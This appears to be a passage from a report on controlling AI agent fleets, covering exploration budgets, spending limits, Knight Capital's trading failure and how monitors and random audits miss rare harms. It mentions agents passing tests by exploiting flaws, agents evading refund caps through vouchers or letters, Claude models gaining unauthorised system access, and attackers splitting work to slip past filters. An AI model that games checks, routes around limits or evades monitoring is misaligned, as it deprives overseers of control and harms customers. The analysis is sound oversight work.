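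An operator can also limit what exploration costs overall. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who would like to try new versions of a website but cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind current revenue at any point. They require that, for every number of decisions t,

total expected reward after t decisions ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average reward of the existing method, called the baseline, and α is the share the manager is willing to lose.

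Suppose the retailer's usual treatment of a complaint is worth $10 and α is 0.1, so the fleet must average at least $9 per complaint. Each complaint handled the usual way earns $1 above this floor, which the fleet can save for experiments. If an untried option might be worth nothing, one trial could use up $9, the surplus from nine ordinary complaints. Once the evidence shows that the option is worth at least $8, a trial uses up at most $1, and at $9 or more it uses up nothing. The amount of exploration thus depends on what the fleet has learned, and nobody has to pick a percentage of complaints to experiment on.

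At each decision, the algorithm from Wu and colleagues selects the option with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning the highest average that is still plausible given the results so far. It then pessimistically estimates what the running total would be if it took that option. If this estimate is above the floor, it takes the option, and otherwise it uses the baseline. Wu and colleagues compare this with building up a large surplus before exploring freely, which has much higher worst-case regret.

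They prove that the floor holds at every moment, not just at the end, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ. This guarantee covers the average rewards of the chosen options, so the reward actually received can still fall below the floor through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the reward actually received, and assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

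Wu and colleagues first assume that the company knows its baseline, which is reasonable for a method it has used for years. They then show that the algorithm can learn the baseline as it goes, with regret of the same order. The assumption about losses is harder to meet. Each option's average reward must lie within a known range, and chance variation around that average must be no more extreme than a bell curve of known width allows. A $50,000 loss that occurs once in 10,000 trials is far more extreme than that. After 1,000 trials, such a loss has probably not occurred, and the algorithm would keep exploring an option that loses money. A version for rewards that follow no fixed pattern drops the bell-curve requirement, but it requires every reward to lie within fixed bounds, and its guarantee on regret is weaker.

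A company could instead budget for the worst case from the start. If each ordinary decision yields $1 of surplus, it takes about 50,000 of them to cover one trial that might lose $50,000. A fleet making two million decisions a day could then run 40 trials a day. The floor is much more useful if the company caps the possible loss first.

The floor also slows learning. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) notes that algorithms of this kind often stay with the baseline for a very long time before exploring. And because the floor applies to a total, the retailer could easily meet it while treating thirty customers a day very badly. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires each decision's expected reward to be close to the baseline's. This protects individuals better if the reward measures what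 they care about, but it rules out any option the company knows nothing about.

### When agents invent the options

In all of these models, someone has listed the options in advance, whereas a language-model agent can invent its own. It may try several approaches to a task at once, call a tool it has never used, or set itself a subgoal that nobody mentioned, such as getting into a carrier's database to trace a parcel.

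A numeric budget suits parallel attempts at a task. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a system that gives each attempt its own copy of the files, keeps the first attempt to succeed and discards the rest. Creating a copy takes less than 350 microseconds, so for a task such as repairing a program, the number of attempts depends mostly on computing costs. More attempts also make it more likely that one passes the test for success by exploiting a flaw in it. The copy covers only files and running programs, so if ten attempts at answering a complaint each email the customer, the customer receives ten emails even though nine of the attempts are discarded.

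An operator who budgets too few trial calls for an unfamiliar tool may learn nothing from them. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), a language model read the record of an agent's trial calls to a tool and decided whether to accept the tool's final action, which was malicious in half of the 170 cases. After one or two rounds of trial calls, the model accepted every action. It began to tell malicious actions from benign ones after three rounds and did best after six.

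Even a generous exploration budget does not guarantee a good result. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gave ten leading AI systems a small programming language and a logic system whose manuals were wrong, so they had to discover the real rules by experiment. Each AI system had four rounds of exploration and was then tested on 70 new problems. In the programming language, the best run reached 89%, compared with at most 11% for systems that got the same number of turns but no feedback. But two runs of one system, Kimi K3, ended at 79.0% and 5.7% under the same budget, and in 6 of the 30 runs the score finished at least 3 points below an earlier level. An operator who judges a new method by the result of a single agent's exploration therefore runs a considerable risk of misjudging it.

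The agents' spending also has to be tracked. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how much more of a budget they would need, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how capable an agent was and how well it predicted this. Software outside the agent should therefore do the tracking.

Limiting the number of subgoals does little to contain them, because one subgoal can involve hundreds of actions that nobody can predict. *Planarian* (2026) lists deleted files and wrong database entries among the accidents to expect, and argues that users, agents and the software around them should all be able to return the system to an earlier state. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which trains agents to explore better, warns that this may also make them more autonomous, and recommends restricted permissions and human oversight of high-stakes actions. The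 retailer might give exploring agents a copy of the order database and block them from making payments or sending messages. The number of trials hardly matters under these restrictions, but even one trial without them may be too risky.

An operator can make the numeric budget meaningful again by having the agents propose options and an ordinary bandit algorithm choose among them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found language models good at suggesting a short list of candidates for such an algorithm. The retailer's agents could draft ten kinds of apology, the operator could strike out the ones that promise something the company won't do, and the algorithm could divide the daily trials among the rest. The operator would review ten options instead of thousands of decisions.

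### Evidence from video platforms

The best evidence that exploration helps outside simulations comes from recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied one of the largest short-video platforms for three months. They explain why ordinary A/B tests often show that exploration has no benefit or does harm. Exploration immediately shows users more videos they may not like, while its benefit takes months to appear. The test and control groups also draw on the same pool of videos, so a good video that one group discovers soon reaches the other.

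To avoid this leak, they divided the videos as well as the users. One group's feed reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these places and had to compete like any other. Exploration found videos that the ordinary ranking would have left unseen. Over the next three months, the number of videos that collected 10,000 further positive reactions was about 48% higher than in the group without exploration, and the number that reached ten million was about 54% higher.

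To test separately whether users benefited, they hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew with time. They infer that a larger pool would have the opposite effect, but concede that this may hold only up to a point. In a more direct test, they used a bandit algorithm to rank videos for six weeks, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. *PIE* (2023) reports that exploration on Facebook's video service increased strong connections between viewers and creators by 3.5% in a four-week test.

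Both studies come from companies describing their own products, and Google used "satisfied" to mean that a model predicted a good survey answer. The finding that short tests understate the value of exploration seems sound, because it follows from how the tests work. But a bad trial on these platforms wastes only a few seconds of a user's time, so the studies are weak evidence for exploration where a trial can cost someone money.

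### Who bears the trials

A company that explores gives some current customers what it estimates is worse treatment so that it can treat later customers better. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles of research ethics to systems that explore automatically: respect for persons (protecting their autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (distributing that risk fairly). They worry most about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. For example, a navigation service can learn whether a side road is quick only by sending some drivers down it.

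*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that a minority can do worse because a majority uses the same system, even when one policy would be best for everybody. In the paper's example, a standard algorithm's regret for the minority keeps growing when it serves both groups but stays constant when it serves the minority alone. A slight variation of the example reverses the effect. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls the example "somewhat pathological" because the harm disappears if the system runs for long enough, but people who use the system before then may still be harmed. Raghavan and colleagues also find that if users differ enough from one another, a greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any other, because their variety supplies the information that deliberate trials would have produced.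 An operator should check whether this is the case before imposing trials on anybody.

Companies seldom ask for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) tested a learning system that chose how a social network responded to suspected abuse. The researchers argued that people who knew about the study might behave differently, and that those who agreed to take part might not be typical. Their reviewers accepted the network's terms of service as sufficient notice. The risk of bias is a real difficulty for research, but terms of service are a poor substitute for consent, since hardly anyone reads them. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users value transparency above every other feature of a social-media experiment.

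In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Michelle Meyer makes the good counterargument that testing two options without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one of them on everyone by intuition. People object to the experiment but overlook the untested policy, a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". If the retailer switched all its customers to vouchers on a hunch, it would take a bigger risk with them than if it ran a 1% trial, and it might never learn that it was wrong.

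### A fleet that varies loan offers

Suppose a lender's agents answer 10,000 loan applications a day and may vary the offer in 1% of them. Each day, they offer 100 people an interest rate three percentage points above the standard one, which adds $300 to the cost of a $10,000 loan repaid after a year. If most of these people accept, the lender earns more, so the trials cost it nothing by its own measure and its revenue easily stays above any required minimum. Regret measures losses only in the chosen payoff, which here is the lender's revenue, so it leaves out the borrowers' extra cost.

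The trials also may not fall on people at random. An epsilon-greedy rule spreads them evenly, but more efficient algorithms explore where their predictions are most uncertain, which for a lender means people with little credit history. If trials cover 1% of applicants, and such people make up 5% of applicants but get half of the trials, each of them has a 10% chance of being in one, compared with about 0.5% for other applicants.

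Banning exploration would not protect them either. Suppose 8% of people with little credit history fail to repay, and the lender refuses any group whose default rate seems to exceed 10%. If it begins with 20 loans to this group, there is a 21% chance that three or more will not be repaid. In that case, the lender stops lending to the whole group, including the people who would have repaid. Like the greedy fleet with its single voucher, it never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake.

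Meyer's argument supports a trial between two offers if the lender could fairly make either one to everyone and has no reason to think one is better for the borrower. Charging some borrowers a higher rate doesn't meet those conditions, because the lender knows in advance that they will be worse off. It could learn a good deal about how customers respond to price by only lowering rates. To learn about applicants it normally refuses, it could make them small loans and agree beforehand to write off part of the debt if they can't repay. Otherwise, those who couldn't repay would be worse off than if they had been refused.

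Consent is also easier to get here than on a social network, because every applicant already fills in a form. The form could explain that some offers vary and let people ask for the standard one, although those who need money urgently might not feel free to refuse. The operator would still have to cap each group's share of the trials and compare outcomes across groups. If the lender lowers the rate for 100 borrowers a day instead of raising it, the trials cost up to $30,000 a day in lost interest. The person who sets the budget will see that cost, because it appears in the lender's own accounts.

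## Limits on spending, compute and harm

The lender needs a limit that works without anyone monitoring the agents, because recording a cost in the accounts does not stop it from growing. If a fault made the agents lower the rate for all 10,000 applicants instead of 100, they would give away up to $3 million before anyone read that evening's figures.

### Penalties and hard limits

An agent can accept a penalty on its score if breaking the rule raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. A hard limit is different because software outside the agent enforces it, though the two can look much alike in a policy document.

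Suppose the retailer's agents earn 1 point for each satisfied customer and lose 0.5 points for any refund above $200. A customer demands $900 for a $40 kettle. Paying earns a net 0.5 points and refusing earns nothing, so an agent that maximises this score pays. Raising the penalty to 2 points prevents this refund, but not one to a business customer whose satisfaction counts for 3. If the payment system rejects every refund above $200, the agent can't issue either refund, whatever its score would be.

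Penalties suit limits that an agent should sometimes exceed, for example by spending 25 minutes instead of 20 on a difficult complaint. A hard limit allows no exceptions, even for a customer with a genuine $900 claim, so the retailer needs a clerk who can pay her.

### The price of one more dollar

Researchers write the operator's task as a constrained decision problem:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

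Here d is the budget, and the cost can be anything the operator is able to count, such as dollars or hours of computing. A common way to solve the problem is to charge the agent for costs at a price λ, known as the multiplier:

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The right λ is the penalty at which the agent's best policy exactly uses up the budget. If the agent would have stayed under budget without a penalty, λ is zero.

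For example, the retailer might let its agents add a $10 credit to a reply to keep customers who would otherwise leave, with a budget of $6,000 a day.

| Complaint | Customers a day | Won back per 100 credits | Cost per customer won back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 400 | 30 | $33 |
| Late parcel | 500 | 10 | $100 |
| Damaged box | 1,000 | 2 | $500 |

The best plan spends $4,000 on credits for all the lost parcels and the other $2,000 on credits for 200 of the 500 late parcels, winning back 140 customers. One more dollar would go to a late parcel and win back a hundredth of a customer, so λ is 0.01. If a returning customer brings in $150 of profit, that dollar earns $1.50 and the budget is too small. At $9,000, the agents have covered all the late parcels, so the next dollar goes to damaged boxes and λ drops to 0.002. That dollar earns only 30 cents, so the operator should not raise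 the budget above $9,000.

The multiplier λ also shows how penalties and limits differ. Suppose agents earn 1 point per returning customer and lose 0.02 points per dollar spent, with no cap. They give credits only for lost parcels and spend $4,000. If a strike at the carrier doubles lost parcels, they spend $8,000, because the penalty per dollar hasn't changed. Under a cap of $6,000, spending would stop at $6,000 and λ would rise to 0.03. Training software often adjusts λ until average spending meets the cap, but the average then meets the cap only in conditions like those in training.

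### What an average allows

A bound on expected cost still permits rare disasters. Suppose the retailer requires its agents' mistakes to cost no more than 50 cents per complaint on average, or $2,500 a day. Agents could meet this bound by wasting 50 cents on every complaint, or by making a single mistake all year that costs $900,000, such as sending every customer's address to a fraudster. The bound guarantees only that a loss this large happens, on average, on no more than one day in 360.

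An operator could instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of days, which distinguishes the wasteful agents ($2,500) from the others (about $247,000). But someone has to estimate that average, and a year's records, like a short pilot, can easily miss such a rare loss. A cap on the largest single loss makes the estimate unnecessary.

### A thousand agents with $100 each

Allowances add up across a fleet, as the retailer's refund permissions did. If 1,000 agents can each spend $100, together they can spend $100,000, and the total can be higher if nothing limits the number of agents.

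The chance that the fleet loses the whole $100,000 depends on whether agents fail together. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per day of wasting its entire allowance. If the agents fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, wasting $1,000, and more than 30 almost never fail on the same day. If they share a model and an instruction and always fail together, the fleet loses nothing on 99 days in 100 and $100,000 on the other. The average loss is $1,000 a day in both cases. Real fleets presumably fall somewhere in between, but it is hard to tell where from a trial. If the fault is fully shared, a 30-day trial has a 74% chance of showing no failures, however many agents take part.

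Each kind of limit therefore leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Limit | At the retailer | Prevents | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $200 per refund | One enormous payment | Thousands of small ones |
| Per agent | $200 per agent | One agent paying again and again | The same fault in 5,000 agents |
| Aggregate | $90,000 a day | A larger daily total | Losing all of it in minutes |
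| Rate | Ten refunds a minute | A sudden burst | A steady leak all day |

The retailer normally pays five refunds a minute. If a fault made its agents pay 100 a minute at $200 each, they would reach the daily cap in four and a half minutes. A limit of ten refunds a minute would extend this to 45 minutes, which gives a person time to react. Without the daily cap, however, that limit would still allow $1.2 million in refunds over a ten-hour day.

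An aggregate limit needs a single counter that every payment passes through. If 500 agents see a balance of $20,000 at the same moment and each pays $200, they spend $100,000. The counter should therefore reserve the money before an agent pays. The operator may also want to divide the $90,000 among types of complaint, so that a fault in handling one type doesn't use up the refund money for the others.

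Computing costs multiply in the same way. If each agent can spend $5, a tree of 1,111 agents can spend $5,555, and more if the tree grows. If every agent instead has to fund its sub-agents from its own allowance, an orchestrator with $500 can't cause more than $500 of spending, however many agents it starts.

### How many failures to accept

Some failures will get past any set of limits. Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, uses an error budget to decide how many to accept. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines this budget as one minus the service's availability target, so a target of 99.99% leaves a budget of 0.01%. In an example from *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on the subject, a service with that target handles 2.5 million requests a day and can fail 250 of them.

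Google uses an error budget to settle a recurring argument between developers, who want to release new code quickly, and reliability engineers, who want to avoid outages. Product managers set a reliability target for the quarter, and a monitoring system measures the result. The budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If the target is 99.999% and one fault makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail, that fault uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers can release code until the budget runs out, and then releases stop for a while and engineers work on reliability. Google notes that this depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop a release. A fleet operator could apply the same rule to new models, changed instructions and wider permissions.

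Across a fleet, however, a high success rate can still allow a lot of harm. A 99.9% target over a billion decisions a month allows a million failures, or about 23 a minute. Under the same target, the retailer's 40,000 daily decisions could include 40 failures. Since each complaint takes eight decisions, a 99.9% target per decision works out to about 99.2% per customer.

Failures can share one budget if they do about the same amount of harm and happen separately, like 40 late replies to 40 different customers. False accusations of fraud belong in another budget. If 40 failures all affect customers who write in Polish, they need attention even if each is minor. Google contrasts an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google would take the whole service offline while it repaired the second fault, although many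 more requests would fail as a result.

Separate budgets for late replies and false accusations keep good performance on one from offsetting harm from the other. If an operator combined them, counting a late reply as 1 point and a false accusation as 1,000, a month with few late replies would leave room for extra false accusations, which a hard limit exists to prevent. A budget of zero for false accusations can mean that a single one suspends the agents' power to close accounts until a person finds out why it happened, though it can't guarantee that there will be none.

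Agents also make failures harder to count. A web server usually returns an error code when it fails, but an agent that refuses a valid claim still records the task as completed.

### Budgets for advertising

Advertisers have used software to bid for advertising space for years. An auction can take place while a web page loads, too quickly for a person to bid, so the advertiser sets a daily budget and perhaps a target return, such as $4 of sales for each dollar spent, and the software chooses the bids.

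The multiplier, λ, can determine each bid. Suppose the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, and the advertiser wants the highest dollar sales its budget can buy. The best bid is the expected sales from showing the advert, divided by λ. If the expected sales are $2 and λ is 4, the software bids 50 cents. If the money is running out too early in the day, the software raises λ to 5 and bids 40 cents for the same space.

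A target return is an average, so meeting it doesn't mean that all the spending was profitable. If the first $1,000 brings in $8,000 of sales and the next $1,000 brings in only $500, the campaign returns $4.25 per dollar and meets its target, although the advertiser lost money on the second $1,000. The sales figure is also only a proxy for the sales the adverts caused, since some of those customers would have bought the product anyway.

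Advertisers can tolerate this because a wrong bid usually costs very little and the budget caps the total. However, the budget does not prevent an advert for a toy car from appearing beside a report of a fatal crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software can lose large sums quickly, so regulators require some limits on it. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of implausible price or size. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

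Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, eight months after the rule came fully into force. This account comes from a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

Knight's order router filled a customer's order, the "parent", by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

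In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer registered that it had filled the parent order.

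From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in 74 others it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

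Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any software that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

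Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide capital threshold that would block orders automatically. Its position limits did not count orders that had been sent but not yet filled. Its price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already used the kind of control that the router needed, with strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit.

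Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks generated price quotes from test data. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule. The SEC did not accept this as certifying that the controls themselves complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

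### What European rules add

Several provisions in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, address what went wrong at Knight. A firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, and every order it sends must immediately count towards its pre-trade limits. The trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds. The firm also needs a "kill functionality", which the text of the US rule does not mention, to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

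This automatic switch-off would probably have prevented most of Knight's loss. A five-second alert would have helped less, because Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds and the staff who saw the problem couldn't stop it quickly. Cancelling unfilled orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns the trader, who should have to dismiss it deliberately, for example by entering the order again. A block counts as hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it, and traders must not get round it by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA also says that firms should not rely only on limits for individual child orders, but should check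 the running total against the parent order in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. The retailer needs a similar check on total refunds, because an agent that can't refund $300 at once could pay $150 twice.

ESMA also considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if software chose the price, timing or any other parameter of an order, even if a person authorises each order. A trader's approval therefore does not replace the limits.

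Rules do not guarantee good limits, as Knight's case shows. In a 2024 review, ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were not always robust. As a second safeguard, trading venues must limit how many orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's unfilled orders, according to provisions reproduced by the legal service Better Regulation.

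### Harm that has no meter

Much of this applies to general-purpose agents. The retailer should enforce its cap at the last point before money leaves the company, and the cap should include refunds that agents have approved but not yet paid. Someone outside the team that runs the agents should have a say in setting the cap. RTS 6 also allows exceptions. A firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The retailer could handle the genuine $900 claim the same way.

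Limits are easier to enforce in trading, though, because every order has a size and a price and has to reach a trading venue. A general-purpose agent can cause the same loss by several routes. If the payment system blocks a $500 refund, an agent might send five $100 vouchers through the marketing system, or write a letter promising the money, which a court could hold the retailer to. An agent rewarded for satisfying customers gains from finding such a route, so the operator has to cap spending through every channel that can commit the company's money and withdraw access to the ones agents don't need.

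Harms other than financial loss are harder still to limit, because nothing records them as they happen. If an agent wrongly accuses a customer of fraud, the customer may lose sleep or a job offer, and the retailer may never hear of it. The operator can only cap the number of actions that could cause harm, such as closing accounts, deleting files or opening customer records. If the fleet normally closes three accounts a day for suspected fraud, a cap of ten means a faulty rule can affect at most ten people before someone has to look at it. A sub-agent that settles one complaint needs one customer's record, so it should be able to open only that record. But a cap on the number of letters sent would not prevent a single letter from revealing a medical condition to the wrong person.

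Limits also apply only to the company's own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that dealings between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If customers start using their own agents to complain, and those agents find wording that nearly always gets a refund, every payment could still be under $200. The retailer could stop its own agents but not the customers', and the open internet has no exchange that could cut them off.

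## Monitoring by samples, alerts and other machines

Somebody has to notice the harm that limits don't prevent, such as thousands of undeserved refunds under $200 each. No person can read 40,000 decisions a day, so software does most of the reading. The fleet operator decides what the software looks for, how many other cases people check, and which cases go straight to a person.

### From the log to a person

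Monitoring starts with a log, the record of what each agent saw, did and sent. Without one, nobody can check afterwards what the agents did, but logs are far too long to read in full. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a simple trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. If each of the retailer's complaints produced a tenth as much text, reading one day's logs would take 30 people the whole day.

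An online monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out and either allows or blocks it. The monitor may be a fixed rule or another AI model. It can prevent harm, but it has only seconds to decide and often has little information beyond the action itself. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, so it can follow a complaint from start to finish and compare agents with one another. However, it can't block actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

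People can also audit cases at random to find failures that nobody thought to write a check for. The last step is to escalate the most serious cases, whatever their source.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how it monitors its own agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research AI does itself, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic measures oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These are roughly the share of activity that monitors examine, how long a check takes, and how often a case is sent for further review.

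Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the fullest press account of the oversight figures for the fleet of about 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform. An online monitor examined every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. An offline system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week went to people.

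Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the offline system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Readers can use this rate to work out the total and the share that a person sees.

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Total, worked out from the flag rate | 50 to 100 million | |
| Flagged for further automated review | 100,000 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 |
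| Escalated to a person | 50 | 1 in 1 to 2 million |

People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At an hour each, the 50 cases would keep little more than one full-time reviewer busy.

A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, or two to five per transcript, which seems very few for research and engineering work. This may be because the offline system covers more than this one platform, or because a transcript is only a short piece of an agent's work.

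The other two measurements help explain why oversight matters to Anthropic. By August, 26% of the company's AI research and development involved Claude doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised, up from less than 1% in February. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for this research went to safety work. According to Infobae, Anthropic believes that individual agents rarely misbehave, but that a single decision could have greater consequences as automation increases.

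These are the company's own figures, and the press accounts do not report what share of harmful decisions the monitors let through, how many of the 21,000 blocks were mistakes, or what the 50 weekly cases turned out to be. A monitor may block very little because the agents behave well or because it misses most of what they do wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one decision in a million is harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions and wrongly blocks 0.002% of harmless ones. Over a billion decisions, the results are:

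harmful decisions: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000

caught: 1,000 × 90% = 900

missed: 1,000 − 900 = 100

false alarms: about 1,000,000,000 × 0.002% = 20,000

Only one in 23 alarms is real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99.998% of harmless decisions, because there are so many harmless decisions that even this tiny error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

These assumed rates add up to 20,900 blocks, almost the same as Anthropic's total. But very different fleets would produce about the same number:

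| Harmful decisions | Share caught | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 20,900 | 20,990 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 | 20,000 | 20,900 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 11,000 | 21,000 |

The number of missed decisions ranges from 10 to 90,000, and nobody could tell these fleets apart from the number of blocks.

Spending five minutes on each of the 20,900 alarms would take 11 people working full time. They would also see 22 false alarms for every real one, which is likely to make them careless. The usual remedy is a second monitor that sorts the alarms. If it passes on 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, people receive 810 real cases and 200 false ones, which take about 84 hours to review. But the second monitor also discards 90 real cases, which raises the number of harmful decisions people never learn of from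 100 to 190.

Anthropic's offline system narrows 100,000 flagged transcripts to 50, so it must involve a similar trade-off. If 200 of the transcripts were serious, at least 150 would never reach a person.

Anthropic has published some detection rates, but for a monitor with a different purpose. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation just after replying to the user. With the model Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. The 78% excludes harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the true detection rate could be lower.

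A false-positive rate of 1% would mean ten million false alarms in a billion decisions. That rate may be acceptable here because the system only marks conversations for later investigation. A monitor that stops agents from working must have a much lower false-positive rate.

### How many cases to draw at random

Random audits can find what the monitors miss, because they don't depend on a monitor's suspicions. If a failure occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator needs this number to be no more than 5%, which gives a simple rule:

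sample size ≈ 3 ÷ p

| How often the failure occurs | Cases to review | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

The retailer can review the 300 cases in a month by checking ten a day. Finding a one-in-a-million failure this way would take more than 1,500 people working for a month.

By the same rule, a clean audit can still leave many failures undetected. If 300 random cases contain no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but a 1% rate would still affect 50 of the retailer's customers a day. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, they need to review twice as many cases to reach the same confidence.

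Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes Anthropic's August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July. It says that Anthropic reviewed some of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. That traffic included incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. At 0.2%, a random sample has a one in 500 chance of including any particular transcript, and about a one in 50 chance of including a transcript from an incident that runs through ten. An incident would have to run through about 1,500 transcripts for that chance to reach 95%.

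Random audits therefore work for frequent failures, but rare and serious failures need a check on every action that could cause them. A clerk already approves the retailer's account closures and its refunds above $100, so the operator could add random checks of one in a hundred smaller refunds and one in a thousand parcel traces. If people pick the cases at random within each group, the operator can still estimate the failure rate for the whole fleet.

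### What totals hide

A fleet operator's totals can look normal while a small group of customers is served very badly. Suppose customers normally reopen 5% of the retailer's complaints, or about 250 a day. Fifty customers a day write in Polish, and the agents wrongly refuse half of them. If all 25 reopen their complaints, the total rises to about 275. Chance alone moves it by 15 or more on roughly one day in three, so nobody would pay much attention.

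A random audit of all complaints would need 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including one of these refusals. An audit of complaints in Polish would need only five, but someone has to think to check that group. Software can compare results across categories such as language, region and product, but a hundred such comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms even if the agents treated everyone alike.

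Steps that each look harmless can also add up to harm, like the 400 refunds of $18 that all went to the same four addresses. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that attackers split up harmful work to get past filters that examine one request at a time. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, they divided the work among several AI agents. On 23 November, Anthropic began publicly testing a service for business customers that looks for patterns across requests and refers suspicious ones to the customer's own security team.

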